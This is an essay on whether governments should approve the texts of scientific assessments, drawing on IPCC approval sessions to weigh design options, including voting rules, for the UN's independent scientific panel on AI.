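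Pouget and his co-authors also argue that an outside report can influence the UN without formal coordination if it is good enough. Their example is the Stern Review on the economics of climate change, which the British government commissioned and published in 2006. Other governments had even less involvement in this report, but people cited it widely and the UN drew on it in its own work. The International AI Safety Report, which Britain also commissioned, could gain influence in the same way.

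None of these comparisons can isolate the effect of approval. Governments at the IPCC also choose the scope, nominate authors and comment on drafts, and any of these steps might explain why they use the reports. Bommasani traces the IPCC's credibility to government involvement in selecting experts and setting the scope, together with external review. An AI panel could copy these features without an approval session. The subjects also differ, because replacing a refrigerant is cheaper than replacing coal, so governments might have acted faster on ozone than on climate under any procedure.

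Failures are just as hard to interpret. The *Global Environment Outlook* had trouble at the UN Environment Assembly, and the lack of an approved summary may have reduced its influence. But the dispute over fossil fuels could have caused both the lack of an approved summary and the trouble at the Assembly. Nobody has tested these explanations by comparing similar reports on the same subject, some approved and some not.

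### How governments received the UN AI Panel's report

The Panel presented its preliminary report at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries attended, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. When the report came out, António Guterres had said, "We can no longer say we did not know", a phrase Ressa repeated. The Geneva meeting was the first test of whether it was enough for governments to know of the findings without having agreed to them.

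Several officials treated the report as authoritative. Egriselda López of El Salvador, who co-chaired the meeting with Tammsaar, told journalists that "we already have the scientific evidence", according to the UN's *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Roberto Viola of the European Commission, speaking for all EU member states in the EU's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), said the preliminary findings had already made an important contribution. He also said it was critical that the Panel be able to work free of external pressure or influence.

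The EU valued the report partly for its independence, which counts against the claim that governments trust only what they have helped to write. But the EU had always wanted such a panel and had little reason to resist its findings, so a better test would be how a government responds to findings that embarrass it.

The United States might have been that government, but its objection was more basic. Eight days after the Assembly appointed the experts, the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios said the US "totally" rejected global governance of AI (AFP, *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*, 2026). The Panel hadn't yet met, so he can't have been reacting to anything it wrote. An approval session would have given the US a reason to take part and a chance to block the text.

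The meeting's outcome suggests that governments took up some findings more readily than others. At the launch, Ressa had summed up the report in three headlines: the pace of AI isn't slowing, power is concentrating, and control isn't guaranteed. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas of emerging agreement that the Dialogue's co-chairs identified afterwards: the promise of AI for development, the divides between countries, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for international cooperation.

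The point about divides matches part of the Panel's warning about concentrated power. The list mentions risks in general terms, but not the risk that people may fail to control advanced AI. Governments had ranked capacity-building first before the meeting, and their priorities seem to have changed little after the report. But the list is the co-chairs' account of two days of discussion, so a government may well have raised loss of control without the list including it.

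Even where governments agreed, they sometimes agreed on less than the list implies. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis by three legal scholars, found no mention of human rights, dignity or freedom in the statement by the Group of 77 and China. Japan's and Türkiye's statements didn't mention human rights either, while those of the EU, Australia and Uruguay mentioned them explicitly. The scholars thought universal access to AI was the theme most likely to produce commitments.

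A supporter of approval could plausibly argue that if delegates had accepted a sentence on loss of control in June, they would have found it harder to pass over the subject in July. But governments might have rejected the sentence in June, given how they ranked their priorities. The next Dialogue, in May 2027, will be more revealing, because governments will have to decide whether to include the Panel's least welcome findings in the text they negotiate there.

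## Designs between full approval and full independence

Governments can have some influence over an assessment without each being able to block a sentence. Researchers developed two detailed designs for this while the UN was still deciding what sort of panel to create. In a 2024 paper, Pouget and colleagues proposed splitting the work between two reports. A 2025 proposal would keep a single report but let governments vote on changes to it. Under simpler options, governments would only set the questions, comment on drafts or publish a response.

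### Two reports instead of one

Pouget and colleagues doubted that any single body could produce an AI assessment that was rigorous, up to date and broad enough to interest every country. A report confined to the dangers of the most advanced systems would frustrate countries that worry more about missing out on AI. The researchers thought these might include China and France as well as poorer countries. A report on everything would be slower and would give delegates more to dispute. The choice of evidence also involves a trade-off, because peer review takes time and companies keep much of the newest data private.

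They therefore proposed dividing the work between two reports. Scientists and governments would write a UN report together over several years, in a process modelled on the IPCC's. It would cover AI's benefits as well as a wide range of risks, with separate working groups so that countries at every level of AI development would find it useful. Independent academics would publish the other report at least once a year, covering only the risks of advanced AI. Governments might endorse the list of questions for this report, but the academics would control the text.

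The main reason for keeping the two reports apart was to protect the annual one. Its writers would have to make forecasts and sketch scenarios, which delegates could easily politicise. They would also need staff who understood frontier systems, and Pouget and colleagues doubted that the UN could match the expertise of the British institute that supported the first Safety Report. They also worried that the experts would lose some independence if the UN ran both reports. Officials trying to keep a negotiation going might not welcome a colleague's finding that upsets many of the delegates.

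Links between the reports could harm either one. If the academics had to wait for a UN meeting before publishing, a quarrel among governments could delay them, and officials might press them to align their findings with the UN's. If the UN relied entirely on the academics for its account of advanced AI, states that felt excluded from that work might reject the UN report as well. So Pouget and colleagues wanted fairly loose ties. The UN could sign a memorandum publicly requesting the annual report as one input to its own, and the two bodies could send observers to each other's meetings or share a few advisers.

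The annual report would also need a permanent host, and none of the three candidates they considered was strong on every count:

- The OECD, a club of 38 mostly wealthy countries, had the best record of producing yearly technical reports. But China isn't a member, and the organisation's decisions require consensus among its governments.
- The International Science Council, which brings together scientific bodies from around the world, was more independent and more inclusive, but it tends to raise money project by project.
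- The network of national AI safety institutes had close knowledge of the technology, but at the time only ten countries and the EU had committed to creating one.

Governments that can't change a report's text may still be able to veto the panel's budget or renewal if its host decides by consensus, as the OECD does.

### The two-report plan after 2025

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, March 2025), a review of proposals for AI treaties, described both the planned UN panel and a continued Safety Report as particularly promising ways to build scientific consensus. Both now exist, but nobody is producing the slow report written with governments.

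Pouget and colleagues feared that a UN report would take too long to keep up with advanced AI if governments were deeply involved in producing it. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its brief on the Hugging Face breach about two months after the event, without deep government involvement. The brief therefore doesn't prove them wrong, but it suggests that the UN setting isn't what makes an assessment slow.

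Anyone who wanted to carry out the 2024 plan today would probably leave the Safety Report alone and give governments a bigger part in the UN Panel's work. This would be less risky than if the Panel produced the only assessment, because the Safety Report, which no delegate could block, would still come out every year. But the Safety Report depends heavily on Britain, no longer has American backing and has narrowed its scope to frontier risks. If it ended after governments had gained the power to approve the UN Panel's text, there might be no independent international assessment left.

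With two reports, governments can also choose which one to cite. If the negotiated report called a danger "possible" and the experts called it "likely", a minister who wanted to do nothing could cite the negotiated one as the official view. But anyone could compare the two and see the difference, which is hard when the negotiated text is the only one.

Overlap with the Safety Report is a more ordinary problem. At the General Assembly's June 2026 briefing, the British delegate asked how the Panel would avoid duplicating it, according to the UN transcript. The question would be harder to answer if governments negotiated the UN report. Delegates would have good reason to include frontier risks, since those are among the findings governments most need to agree on, but by the time they had agreed on the wording, the academics might have published two or three newer accounts.

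### A council of states that votes

In April 2025, Morse, Trager and Lall's *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* responded to the UN's zero draft with a design for a single panel. Unlike the 2024 paper, which Robert Trager also co-wrote, the proposal put governments and experts into the same process.

The General Assembly would elect 40 member states to an advisory council for three-year terms. Each region would have three or four seats, and the rest would be open to any country, with an understanding that the leading AI countries would normally be included. Scientists would sit on a separate expert committee of 15 to 20 people with no direct ties to industry or government. The Secretary-General would propose the experts, and the council would approve them.

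Four working groups would cover capabilities and risks, effects on society, access to AI, and sustainable development. They would publish findings every six months, and special reports on urgent matters, without needing the council's approval. The expert committee would combine their work into an annual report that included every credible position on disputed points, and would adopt the text by consensus.

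The council could then do three things with the annual report:

- Any single state could add a footnote recording its dissent.
- Two-thirds of the council could amend the experts' wording, voting on each amendment separately.
- The council would approve the final report, by consensus if possible and otherwise by a two-thirds vote.

The experts' wording would stand unless states voted to amend it. With 40 states voting, an amendment would need 27 votes. A single delegation could add a footnote but couldn't hold up a sentence in the way that Saudi Arabia and Kuwait did in Madrid.

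Morse and colleagues chose voting over the IPCC's consensus mainly because an annual report leaves little time for negotiation. They wanted governments to be able to step in on matters of broad concern without delaying everything else. They pointed out that the General Assembly already uses a two-thirds rule for important questions, as does the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose 35-member board approves updates to nuclear safety standards. They compared the footnotes to the reservations that countries enter when they join a treaty without accepting every paragraph.

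These precedents fit only loosely, because voting is a normal way to adopt a rule such as a safety standard, but the votes of 27 governments can't make a panel's finding about the world true. Morse and colleagues could fairly reply that the vote would settle only what governments endorse. But the endorsed text would also be the panel's annual report, so most readers would take it as the scientists' view.

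### How the voting rule changes the result

An invented example illustrates the effect of a voting rule. Suppose the strength of a finding could be rated out of 10, and the experts draft one at 8. Nine governments have to decide on it, and the strongest versions they would accept are rated 2, 5, 6, 7, 8, 8, 9, 9 and 10. A two-thirds majority requires six governments.

| Rule | What happens to the draft | Result |
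|---|---|---|
| All nine must agree | Delegates weaken it until the most reluctant government accepts it | 2 |
| Six must agree | Delegates weaken it until six governments accept it | 7 |
| The draft stands unless six vote to weaken it | Only four governments want it weaker | 8 |
| Six votes to amend and six to approve | Four want it weaker and five accept it | Deadlock, unless some governments compromise |

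If all nine must agree, the government with a limit of 2 decides the result alone. Holdouts at the IPCC often give way after hours of argument, so a real negotiation would probably end above 2. But the rule doesn't require the holdout to move, so any improvement depends on how patient and how easily embarrassed it is.

Requiring six governments to agree raises the result to 7, because six of them have limits of 7 or more. Only five would accept a text at 8.

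Making the draft the default raises the result again, to 8, with the same governments and the same number of votes. Opponents of the draft now need six votes to weaken it, whereas under the ordinary two-thirds rule supporters of the finding need six votes to adopt it. Only the governments with limits of 2, 5, 6 and 7 want something weaker.

Under this default, governments can still weaken some of what the experts write. If the experts had drafted the finding at 9, six governments would have wanted it weaker and could have cut it to 8. The default also protects some mistakes. If the evidence supported only a 6, the four doubtful governments would be right to ask for a change but would still fail to get it.

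### When the text can be neither amended nor approved

Morse and colleagues combine the default with a final vote, and together the two rules can produce a deadlock in which the text can't be changed and can't pass. In the example, every attempt to weaken the draft at 8 fails because its opponents have only four votes. The governments then vote on whether to approve it, but only five accept a finding of that strength, one short of the six needed.

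Either of two compromises would end the deadlock. The government with a limit of 7 could accept a slightly stronger finding than it likes, which would give the draft its sixth vote. Or two of the five governments that accept 8 could join the four doubters and amend the text to 7, which six governments would then approve. Both compromises require only small concessions, but only the first keeps the experts' wording.

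Which side gives way depends partly on what follows a failed vote, and Morse and colleagues include no rule for that. If failure meant no annual report, governments that most wanted one would be under pressure to accept weaker wording, while opponents who didn't mind losing it could wait. With 40 states voting, 14 could refuse approval, although amending a sentence would take 27. The final vote could therefore restore much of the bargaining power that objecting governments lose under the default.

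The danger is smaller than the example suggests, because states would cast the final vote on a whole report. A government that dislikes one sentence may still vote yes because it wants the chapter on access to computing power. It could also vote yes and add a footnote, which might satisfy its ministry at home. Still, a long report gives more governments something to object to, and for some, a single sentence on their own conduct could outweigh everything else.

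The six-monthly reports would further limit the damage from a failed vote, because the working groups would already have published their findings. Governments would have no agreed overview, but the findings would still be public, much as UNEP released its *Global Environment Outlook* after the Nairobi talks collapsed.

A small change could remove most of the problem by letting the expert committee publish the report even if the council failed to approve it. The committee would publish it under its own name, with a notice that governments hadn't endorsed it. Opponents could still withhold their endorsement, but they would gain much less by threatening to. The experts' draft would be the default in the final vote as well as in the votes on amendments.

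### When a majority can overrule the experts

By convention, IPCC authors can refuse inaccurate wording, no matter how many delegations want it. Morse and colleagues describe no such limit. A two-thirds vote would "overrule the AI Expert Committee", so that majority could replace an accurate sentence with a false one.

A majority that size is plausible. The bloc for which Oweke once negotiated has 134 members, just over two-thirds of the UN. On a 40-seat council that mirrored the UN's membership, it would hold about 28 seats, one more than it needed to amend the text. The regional quotas and the places for leading AI countries would probably reduce its share, and its members often disagree with one another. But wealthy countries that opposed much weaker links to governments in 2025 would surely have noticed that the bloc might be able to amend the text on its own.

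The obvious fix is to let the expert committee reject any amendment that contradicts the working groups' published reports. Governments could still change the emphasis, ask for a caveat or move a finding higher up. The experts would need to explain each rejection publicly, since otherwise they could block any amendment they disliked by calling it inaccurate.

The council would also have influence over the experts. Committee members would serve renewable two-year terms, and the council would approve the list of members as well as vote on their text. An expert who hoped to stay on would have some reason not to displease it. A single longer term would avoid this, but the committee would lose experienced people.

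Even with these repairs, the design would leave 153 of the UN's 193 member states without a vote in any given year. That would make decisions more manageable but weaken the main argument for approval, which is that a government finds it hard to dismiss a text it agreed to, because a country outside the council could say it had not agreed.

### Approving only the scope

Governments could approve the questions and let experts answer them. Pouget and colleagues suggested this for their annual expert report, and they described a similar body, the Scientific Committee on Antarctic Research. Its member countries fund it and send delegates who set its main directions, but scientists carry out the work. The drawback they saw was that governments had been slow to act on the committee's science, even though its findings on climate change in Antarctica were robust. Talks on protecting parts of the Southern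 Ocean, for example, had dragged on since 2002. The delay may have little to do with procedure, since countries with interests in those waters could have resisted a report that governments had approved just as easily.

Under this arrangement, the experts would control every word, but they couldn't report on a subject that governments had struck from the list. Governments could also frame a question to invite a comfortable answer, such as by asking how AI can help the police but not how often it leads them to the wrong person. The UN AI Panel already can't cover military AI, and governments watch this restriction closely. In June, Russia's delegate told the co-chairs that the report should deal only with non-military uses. Three months later, the Panel suggested that AI safety may be a matter of collective security, and a government with a broad view of what counts as military could have objected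 to that.

Scope approval can also cause delay. IPCC governments argue over single terms in an outline, and their dispute over the current timetable shows how long they can disagree before anyone has written a finding. An annual AI report could avoid this by defaulting to the previous year's list of questions until governments agreed on a new one. The experts could add subjects that had become urgent.

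Governments can also influence the agenda without approving it. At the June briefing, the EU suggested nine subjects for the Panel's thematic briefs, including cybersecurity, education and the labour market. Co-chair Maria Ressa replied that members had already discussed briefs on the environment and on child safety, both close to subjects on the EU's list. The Panel can turn down such suggestions, which protects its independence, but it may then give a small country's request less weight than one made on behalf of the EU's 27 member states.

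### Publishing government comments with the experts' replies

A panel could send its draft to every government and then publish each comment next to the experts' reply, without holding an approval session. The IPCC publishes its review comments this way once a report is final. The Safety Report already has the beginnings of such a system, since the UK government says that government nominees "advise the Chair on the content". Tucker and colleagues want the UN Panel to publish the evidence people submit to it and its responses to expert feedback, and the Panel could easily do the same with governments' comments.

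The experts would keep the final say but would have to defend their decisions. They would look foolish if they left in a real mistake that a ministry had pointed out, and everyone could read a ministry's request to tone down an embarrassing finding. Publishing the comments would therefore discourage purely political ones while leaving the useful ones. Negotiating the text has roughly the opposite effect, because delegates can trade votes for vaguer wording.

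It could also lead officials to make political comments privately. An official who didn't want a request published could telephone a panel member or mention it to a donor. Experts might soften a sentence before circulating the draft to avoid a public argument with their own government, and no published comment would reveal that. To give readers a fair picture, the Panel would need to record informal contacts as well as formal submissions.

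If each of the 193 member states sent ten comments, the experts would have to write 1,930 replies. Most panel members were already attending two or three meetings a week in the spring of 2026, according to the co-chair Yoshua Bengio. Large ministries would probably send far more than ten comments and small ones might send none, so most of the published comments could come from the governments with the most staff. The secretariat could help by grouping similar comments and offering technical advice to countries that wanted to take part.

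The timetable would have to change too. In June, South Korea's delegate asked the Panel to share its preliminary report before the Geneva meeting. The Panel published it on 1 July, five days before the meeting opened. That gave governments enough time to read the report but not to consult several ministries. A comment period like the IPCC's would require the Panel to finish its draft at least two months earlier, plus the time needed for replies.

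Publishing comments would not commit governments to the findings, though. A government could comment extensively and still reject the report.

### A separate statement by governments

Governments could instead negotiate their own document after the experts publish. It might say which findings they accept, which they dispute and what they intend to do. The General Assembly's resolutions acknowledging the reports of UNSCEAR, the UN's radiation committee, are a modest version of this.

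The experts would control the report and governments would control the statement. In the invented example, nine governments negotiating by consensus might agree on a statement of strength 2, but the experts' report, with a strength of 8, would still be in print for comparison. If the governments failed to agree, the experts would lose only an endorsement.

Negotiators came close to creating something like this for AI in 2025. Under the second revision of the Panel's founding resolution (United Nations, 2025), two co-chairs would write a summary of each annual Dialogue to feed into the review of the Global Digital Compact. According to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*, the next, more ambitious draft referred to a General Assembly resolution on AI governance. This proved contentious, and governments eventually settled for the weaker "common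 understandings".

As CADE describes them, none of these versions would have required governments to respond to the Panel's findings. This is the main weakness of a separate statement, because delegates can fill it with subjects they already agree on and leave out the risk of losing control of advanced AI, as the co-chairs' list did after the 2026 Dialogue. A short political text may also get more attention than a long scientific one, and officials could come to treat it as the summary of the science.

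A stricter rule would help. It could require governments to answer each of the Panel's main findings together, by accepting it, disputing it with reasons or recording that they couldn't agree. If the negotiation failed, individual countries could publish their own answers, so that one holdout couldn't speak for everyone. A government that wanted to avoid a subject could still block agreement every time, but it would have to do so on a specific finding.

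## What government approval does to the wording

Delegates can cut some findings and improve others in a single session, as they did in Madrid. Opponents and supporters of government approval tend to remember the changes that support their own view. To see whether cuts or improvements are more common, researchers have compared complete drafts with the summaries that governments approved.

### Eight summaries before and after

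*A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) makes the broadest comparison, covering the eight summaries from the IPCC's fourth and fifth assessments, published between 2007 and 2014. It compares the draft of each summary that governments received for written comment with the final text.

All eight summaries grew during approval, by amounts ranging from 17% for the 2007 summary on climate impacts to 53% for that year's summary on cutting emissions. In six of the eight, authors and delegates removed at most 17 words for every 100 they added. The exceptions, both from unusually tense sessions, were the 2007 summary on impacts, where they removed 47 words for every 100 added, and the 2014 summary on cutting emissions, where they removed 33.

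These totals combine two stages, the authors' response to written comments and the approval session. Mach and her co-authors could separate the stages for the 2014 summary on impacts because they also had the draft that the summary's authors took into the session. The summary's authors had made 598 of the 886 changes before the session. The other 288 came during the session, tended to be longer, and accounted for 46% of the growth.

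The researchers assigned each change two purposes from a list of eleven. Clarity and scientific rigour made up 38% of the purposes before the session and 23% during it. Policy relevance rose from 6% to 15%, and the addition of examples and concepts rose from 8% to 15%. Changes to how heavily a statement was qualified, such as adding "may" or "could", made up only 5% of the purposes before the session and 6% during it.

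Approval had no consistent effect on readability. Half of the summaries scored better after approval on a standard formula based on word and sentence length, and half scored worse. Most became more cohesive, meaning that they linked their ideas more explicitly. Barkemeyer and colleagues had earlier concluded that approval often made summaries harder to read, but they had left in the strings of chapter references, which distort readability scores.

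Mach and colleagues also measured passages from the fifth assessment that participants had described as politically sensitive:

| Passage | Summary | Words in draft | Words in final text | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed rise in temperature | Physical science, 2013 | 132 | 217 | +64% |
| Apparent pause in warming | Physical science, 2013 | 54 | 128 | +137% |
| Total carbon emissions and warming | Physical science, 2013 | 145 | 275 | +90% |
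| Global economic impacts | Impacts, 2014 | 113 | 259 | +129% |
| Transformation | Impacts, 2014 | 163 | 153 | −6% |
| Box on "dangerous" climate change | Impacts, 2014 | 445 | 593 | +33% |
| Approaches to cutting emissions, including ethics | Cutting emissions, 2014 | 911 | 1,027 | +13% |
| International cooperation | Cutting emissions, 2014 | 677 | 233 | −66% |
| Box on "dangerous" climate change | Synthesis, 2014 | 156 | 0 | −100% |

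Sensitive findings usually got longer. One example is the passage on total carbon emissions, which said that warming rises almost in line with all the carbon dioxide people have ever emitted, implying a fixed "carbon budget" for any temperature limit. China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed it, and criticised one figure for focusing on carbon dioxide and ignoring other greenhouse gases. According to *Changing climate change*, a study of how the idea spread, the passage was reportedly the last part of the summary that delegates approved. But those drafting the chapter had learned from review comments and rumours that a fight was coming and had prepared its text with that in mind, and the finding stayed in.

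Governments approved one of the two boxes on "dangerous" climate change in March 2014, after long discussion, and dropped the other that autumn. So the subject of a finding doesn't by itself determine whether governments approve it. Mach and her colleagues think the mood of a session and how well the scientists in the chair manage it also matter.

### What the counts can't show

A longer passage may be clearer, or it may just have more caveats, and a word count doesn't distinguish the two. Chris Field, one of Mach's co-authors and a co-chair of the working group on impacts, said in an article on the Rainforest Journalism Fund's website that the summary was "one-hundred percent consistent with the science", but that some statements had become "like Christmas trees with 57 different qualifying statements".

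Counting revisions also gives trivial changes the same weight as important ones, such as the loss of a key number. In one trivial change at the 2014 session in Berlin, a delegation spent several minutes getting "peaking in the first half of the century" changed to "peaking before 2050".

The labels are also open to question. Three of the four researchers had edited the report whose 886 changes they classified, and Mach did the classifying, with a co-author checking. It helped that they knew the reasons authors gave for each change, but a delegate's private reason could be different. An example that an oil exporter wanted in the text could still count as "policy relevance". De Pryck concluded that governments may sometimes make the reports policy-irrelevant.

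A harder problem is that the first draft in the comparison may already have been softened. *Defogging Climate Change Communication*, which draws on the experience of a lead author of the IPCC's health chapter, suggests that authors may avoid clear statements after critical comments on earlier drafts. If so, Mach and her colleagues' count would miss those changes because it starts with a later draft. The comments came from other scientists and members of the public as well as governments, so it would be wrong to blame all of the softening on the prospect of government approval. Comparing the first draft of a summary with later ones would catch some of it, but would miss any clear statements that authors chose not to write in the first place.

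### Berlin, April 2014

The Berlin session is the strongest evidence against approval. Delegations from 107 countries met to approve about 30 pages on how to cut emissions, the year before governments were due to conclude a new climate agreement in Paris. The philosopher John Broome, who was there as one of the authors, gives the fullest eyewitness account in *At the IPCC*.

The draft included figures that grouped countries by income. They showed emissions from upper-middle-income countries rising sharply over the previous decade, which helped explain why global emissions were growing faster. A coalition led by Saudi Arabia insisted on deleting every figure that classified countries this way.

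The authors then proposed to tell readers where to find the figures in the full report. Saudi Arabia objected to that too, and wanted to remove all references to any part of the report that mentioned income groups. The Netherlands suggested a footnote recording its objection to the deletion, followed by a list of the missing figures, but this failed. After the delegates broke off to confer at 4.15 on the last morning, Brazil proposed adding a note to the chapters themselves, saying that income groups were scientifically relevant but not necessarily relevant to policy. That failed as well, and the references were removed. The summary lost three figures and ten panels that had shown emissions by region or income group.

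Giovanni Baiocchi, an economist at the University of Maryland, had made similar accusations before Broome did, according to King in *Saudis accused of deleting part of UN climate science report*. Bayer and Crippa (2025), in *Government Influence in Information Production in International Organizations*, think the governments' motive was very likely fear of a precedent, since a category in an IPCC summary could reappear in the climate talks as a reason for some countries to cut emissions faster or pay more.

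The section on international cooperation lost even more of its text. The economist Robert Stavins had drafted it with a Chinese colleague, Zou Ji. Four days after the session, Stavins sent the working group's co-chairs a letter of complaint, which he later published. Delegates reached his section at about 10 p.m. on the Friday, Stavins (2014), in *Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken?*, recalled, and were unwilling to discuss it in plenary. The chairs gave a contact group two hours to find acceptable wording. The group removed almost 75% of the text, including nearly all the explanations and examples. (Mach and colleagues' figure of 66% starts from an earlier draft.)

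Stavins wrote that delegations from rich and poor countries alike treated any text that conflicted with their position in the climate talks as unacceptable. Several delegates, perhaps most, said they were negotiators in those talks. He thought asking them to approve an assessment of their own negotiations created "an irreconcilable conflict of interest". In *Understanding the IPCC*, a follow-up in Resources, he added that governments had not questioned the scientific validity of the text they deleted.

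He was defending his own text, and his letter doesn't prove that every lost sentence should have stayed. But the co-chairs called his questions "relevant and important" in their reply, the IPCC's *Thoughts on the Government Approval Process for SPM.5.2 (International Cooperation)* (2014).

Time probably mattered as much as politics. Broome's group spent three and a half days on a single page about ethics, working from eight in the morning until midnight, and the authors rewrote it repeatedly. When one delegate hinted that his country might delete the whole section, the authors pointed out that they would then be free to go to the press, and the section stayed in. Stavins's group had two hours late on a Friday night, and deletion is the quickest way to reach consensus when delegates disagree and have little time.

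### True sentences and missing findings

The critics do not claim that any of this put a falsehood in the summary. Broome wrote that the summary "contains nothing that has not been approved by the authors", but that the process prevented it from giving a complete picture. Removing something readers needed to know is a different kind of damage from introducing an error, because every remaining sentence can still be right.

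Government approval can remove much of a finding's content without introducing an error, as it did with the verdict on the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set emission targets for rich countries. The draft said that the Protocol "has had limited effects on global emissions" because some countries never ratified it, some missed their targets, and it covered only part of the world economy. The approved version says that the Protocol "offers lessons" about participation, implementation, flexibility and environmental effectiveness, but doesn't say what the lessons are.

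A government could fairly have asked for more caution, because the authors had rated their own verdict as having "medium evidence, low agreement". But the approved sentence has the same rating, and it is hard to see how experts could disagree much about whether a treaty offers lessons.

Tol says that the omitted text summed up, with "stark clarity and brevity", a large body of research on why countries struggle to agree binding emission targets. Governments removed the text in April 2014. That December, in Lima, they gave up on negotiated binding targets and turned to pledges that each country would set for itself. Experienced negotiators had openly discussed this change for years, so they didn't need the IPCC to tell them about it, but the omission may have left officials and journalists who read only the summary less informed.

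Omissions can mislead too. A reader who learns that global emissions are accelerating, but not that much of the growth is in upper-middle-income countries, may assume that the countries that emitted the most in the past are still driving the increase. The full report and the longer technical summary gave the figures, and both Stavins and Broome stressed that governments hadn't changed either document. But Broome doubted that anyone would read a 2,000-page report, and delegates had removed the references that would have told readers where to find the figures.

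Governments have sometimes used approval to do more than omit findings. In the 1995 assessment, economists put a monetary value on lives lost to climate change, based on what people would pay to reduce a risk. The method gave poor people's lives a lower value because they can pay less. Developing countries, led by India, were outraged. Tol complains that the summary "disowns the chapter", which he sees as politics overriding research. I think many readers would side with India on the ethics, and the case shows that governments can object to a finding's assumptions as well as its embarrassing implications.

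The defenders of the Berlin process made a related point, that grouping countries by income is a choice. Authors could instead have grouped them by emissions per person or by total emissions since 1850, and each grouping would make different countries look responsible. In *Science* that July, three of the report's authors, Navroz Dubash, Marc Fleurbaey and Sivan Kartha, discussed the political implications of how data are presented. Mach and colleagues report that the three wanted scientists and governments to keep producing summaries together, and opposed insulating authors from politics.

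That is a good argument for showing more than one grouping. It is a poor argument for showing none, which is what consensus produced.

The two camps also overlap. Ottmar Edenhofer, who co-chaired the Berlin session, later wrote with several colleagues that the reports owed much of their authority to governments having accepted every word. They also admitted that this could lead to a "dilution of the key messages", according to Factory Magazin's *World climate reports need more policy relevance*. Field called the approval process "a little jewel" in an interview for Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?*, though his own session had gone fairly well. Stavins eventually accepted the cuts in Berlin because he thought governments would otherwise reject the whole summary. If that was typical, an author's consent to the final text is weak evidence that the author was happy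 with it.

### Evidence from later summaries

Governments have taken a growing interest in these texts. Forty-two governments sent 4,954 comments on a 43-page draft of the next summary on cutting emissions, or about 115 a page. Bayer and Crippa found that oil-producing countries were more active than others, and that governments in general focused on passages about their own industries or vulnerabilities. After this round of written comments, the summary grew by 28%, from 17,359 words to 22,212.

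The same two researchers then checked what the comments achieved. For *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports* (Crippa and Bayer, 2026), research assistants compared the drafts from before and after the written round. The drafters had acted on 31% of comments, and 8% of comments led them to delete something, if only a word. The assistants counted any change in the spirit of a comment as acting on it, so governments got exactly what they asked for less than 31% of the time.

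The researchers describe the result as substantial political influence. I'm not sure that follows, because some of the successful comments were good editing. The United States asked why solar power had a much smaller share of the electricity market than wind when the world had about the same capacity of each. The authors responded by adding that a given capacity of wind produces about twice as much electricity as solar, which readers of the figure would want to know. They also rejected many requests, including one from Argentina to replace "plant-based diets" with "low carbon options".

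More worryingly, some governments did better than others for reasons unrelated to the quality of their comments. Authors were more likely to accept a comment from the country where they worked. When about a third of the academics responsible for a passage worked in the commenting country, the estimated chance of acceptance was 20 percentage points higher than when none did. Crippa and Bayer suspect that career incentives are the reason, since governments fund research and make prestigious appointments. But in their experiment, IPCC authors showed no such favouritism when given invented comments with randomly assigned nationalities, although the experiment was too small to rule it out.

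If the pattern is real, removing the approval session would leave this kind of influence in place, because all of this happened earlier, in a round of comments that authors were free to reject. The pattern therefore matters for insulated panels too. The International AI Safety Report has a similar round, and its writers also have careers in particular countries.

Reports suggest that the March 2023 session that approved the IPCC's synthesis was more like the one in Berlin. Finland wanted to say that fossil fuels were the root cause of climate change, but Saudi Arabia objected and the line stayed out, according to EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text*. One of the headline statements, reproduced in the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–19 March 2023* (2023), attributes rising emissions to "unsustainable energy use" and to how people use land, live,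 consume and produce. That is true, but it doesn't specify which energy use is unsustainable.

Finland had tried to make the text blunter, and the need for consensus stopped it, just as it stops governments that want to water a sentence down. But a government that wants the text to say less can usually accept leaving the point out, while one that wants it to say more needs every other government to agree.

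Some journalists made a stronger accusation about 2023. Inside Climate News' *Corporate Interests ‘Watered Down’ the Latest IPCC Climate Report, Investigations Find* cites reports that fossil fuel and meat producers won changes that "directly contradict scientific evidence". If so, the authors failed to keep out wording that contradicts the evidence, which is what the procedure does best. The Finnish example doesn't show such a failure, because leaving out a true sentence doesn't contradict the evidence. Establishing so serious a charge would require comparing the draft with the final wording.

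A summary can fail to win governments' approval when its authors refuse to change their findings. This happened to the summary of the *Global Environment Outlook* in 2025, according to e-mc2.gr's *U.S., Other Petrostates ‘Hijack the Process’, Derail Consensus on UN Environment Report*. Britain issued a statement on behalf of 28 other countries insisting that "science is not negotiable". The findings kept their wording but were published without governments' approval. A count of revisions would not include this case, because there is no approved text to compare with the draft.

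Government approval usually lengthens a summary and often improves its explanations. It seldom makes a sentence false. Its worst effects are concentrated in a few passages, which tend to be those that bear directly on what governments are negotiating elsewhere.

### Two sentences about AI

No government has negotiated the findings of the UN AI Panel, so applying this pattern to them is guesswork. Two statements from the preliminary report are useful test cases because they differ in the ways that seem to have mattered in Berlin.

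One is the estimate that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15%. The other is the statement by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI that "reliable methods for retaining control over highly autonomous AI systems are lacking."

I would guess that governments are more likely to cut the computing figures than the second sentence, even though the second sentence is more alarming and its evidence is less settled. The figures look much more like what delegates cut in Berlin. They are numbers, they sort countries into haves and have-nots, and a government could use them in an argument about who owes what to whom.

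The United States might object that the figures invite demands to share its computing power or reduce its companies' lead. China might dislike a figure that puts it so far behind, although it could also find the American figure useful. European governments might notice that all countries other than the United States and China together have only 10%. Developing countries would have good reason to fight to keep the numbers, which support the case for wider access. A likely compromise is "computing power is concentrated in a small number of countries", which would be true but would hide the fact that one country has five times as much as the next.

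The comparison with Berlin isn't perfect. American officials might be proud of the 75% figure and happy to leave it in. There is also no treaty on computing power for a delegate to protect, whereas many of the delegates in Berlin were in the middle of climate talks. Governments would be more likely to remove the figures if they began negotiating over access to chips.

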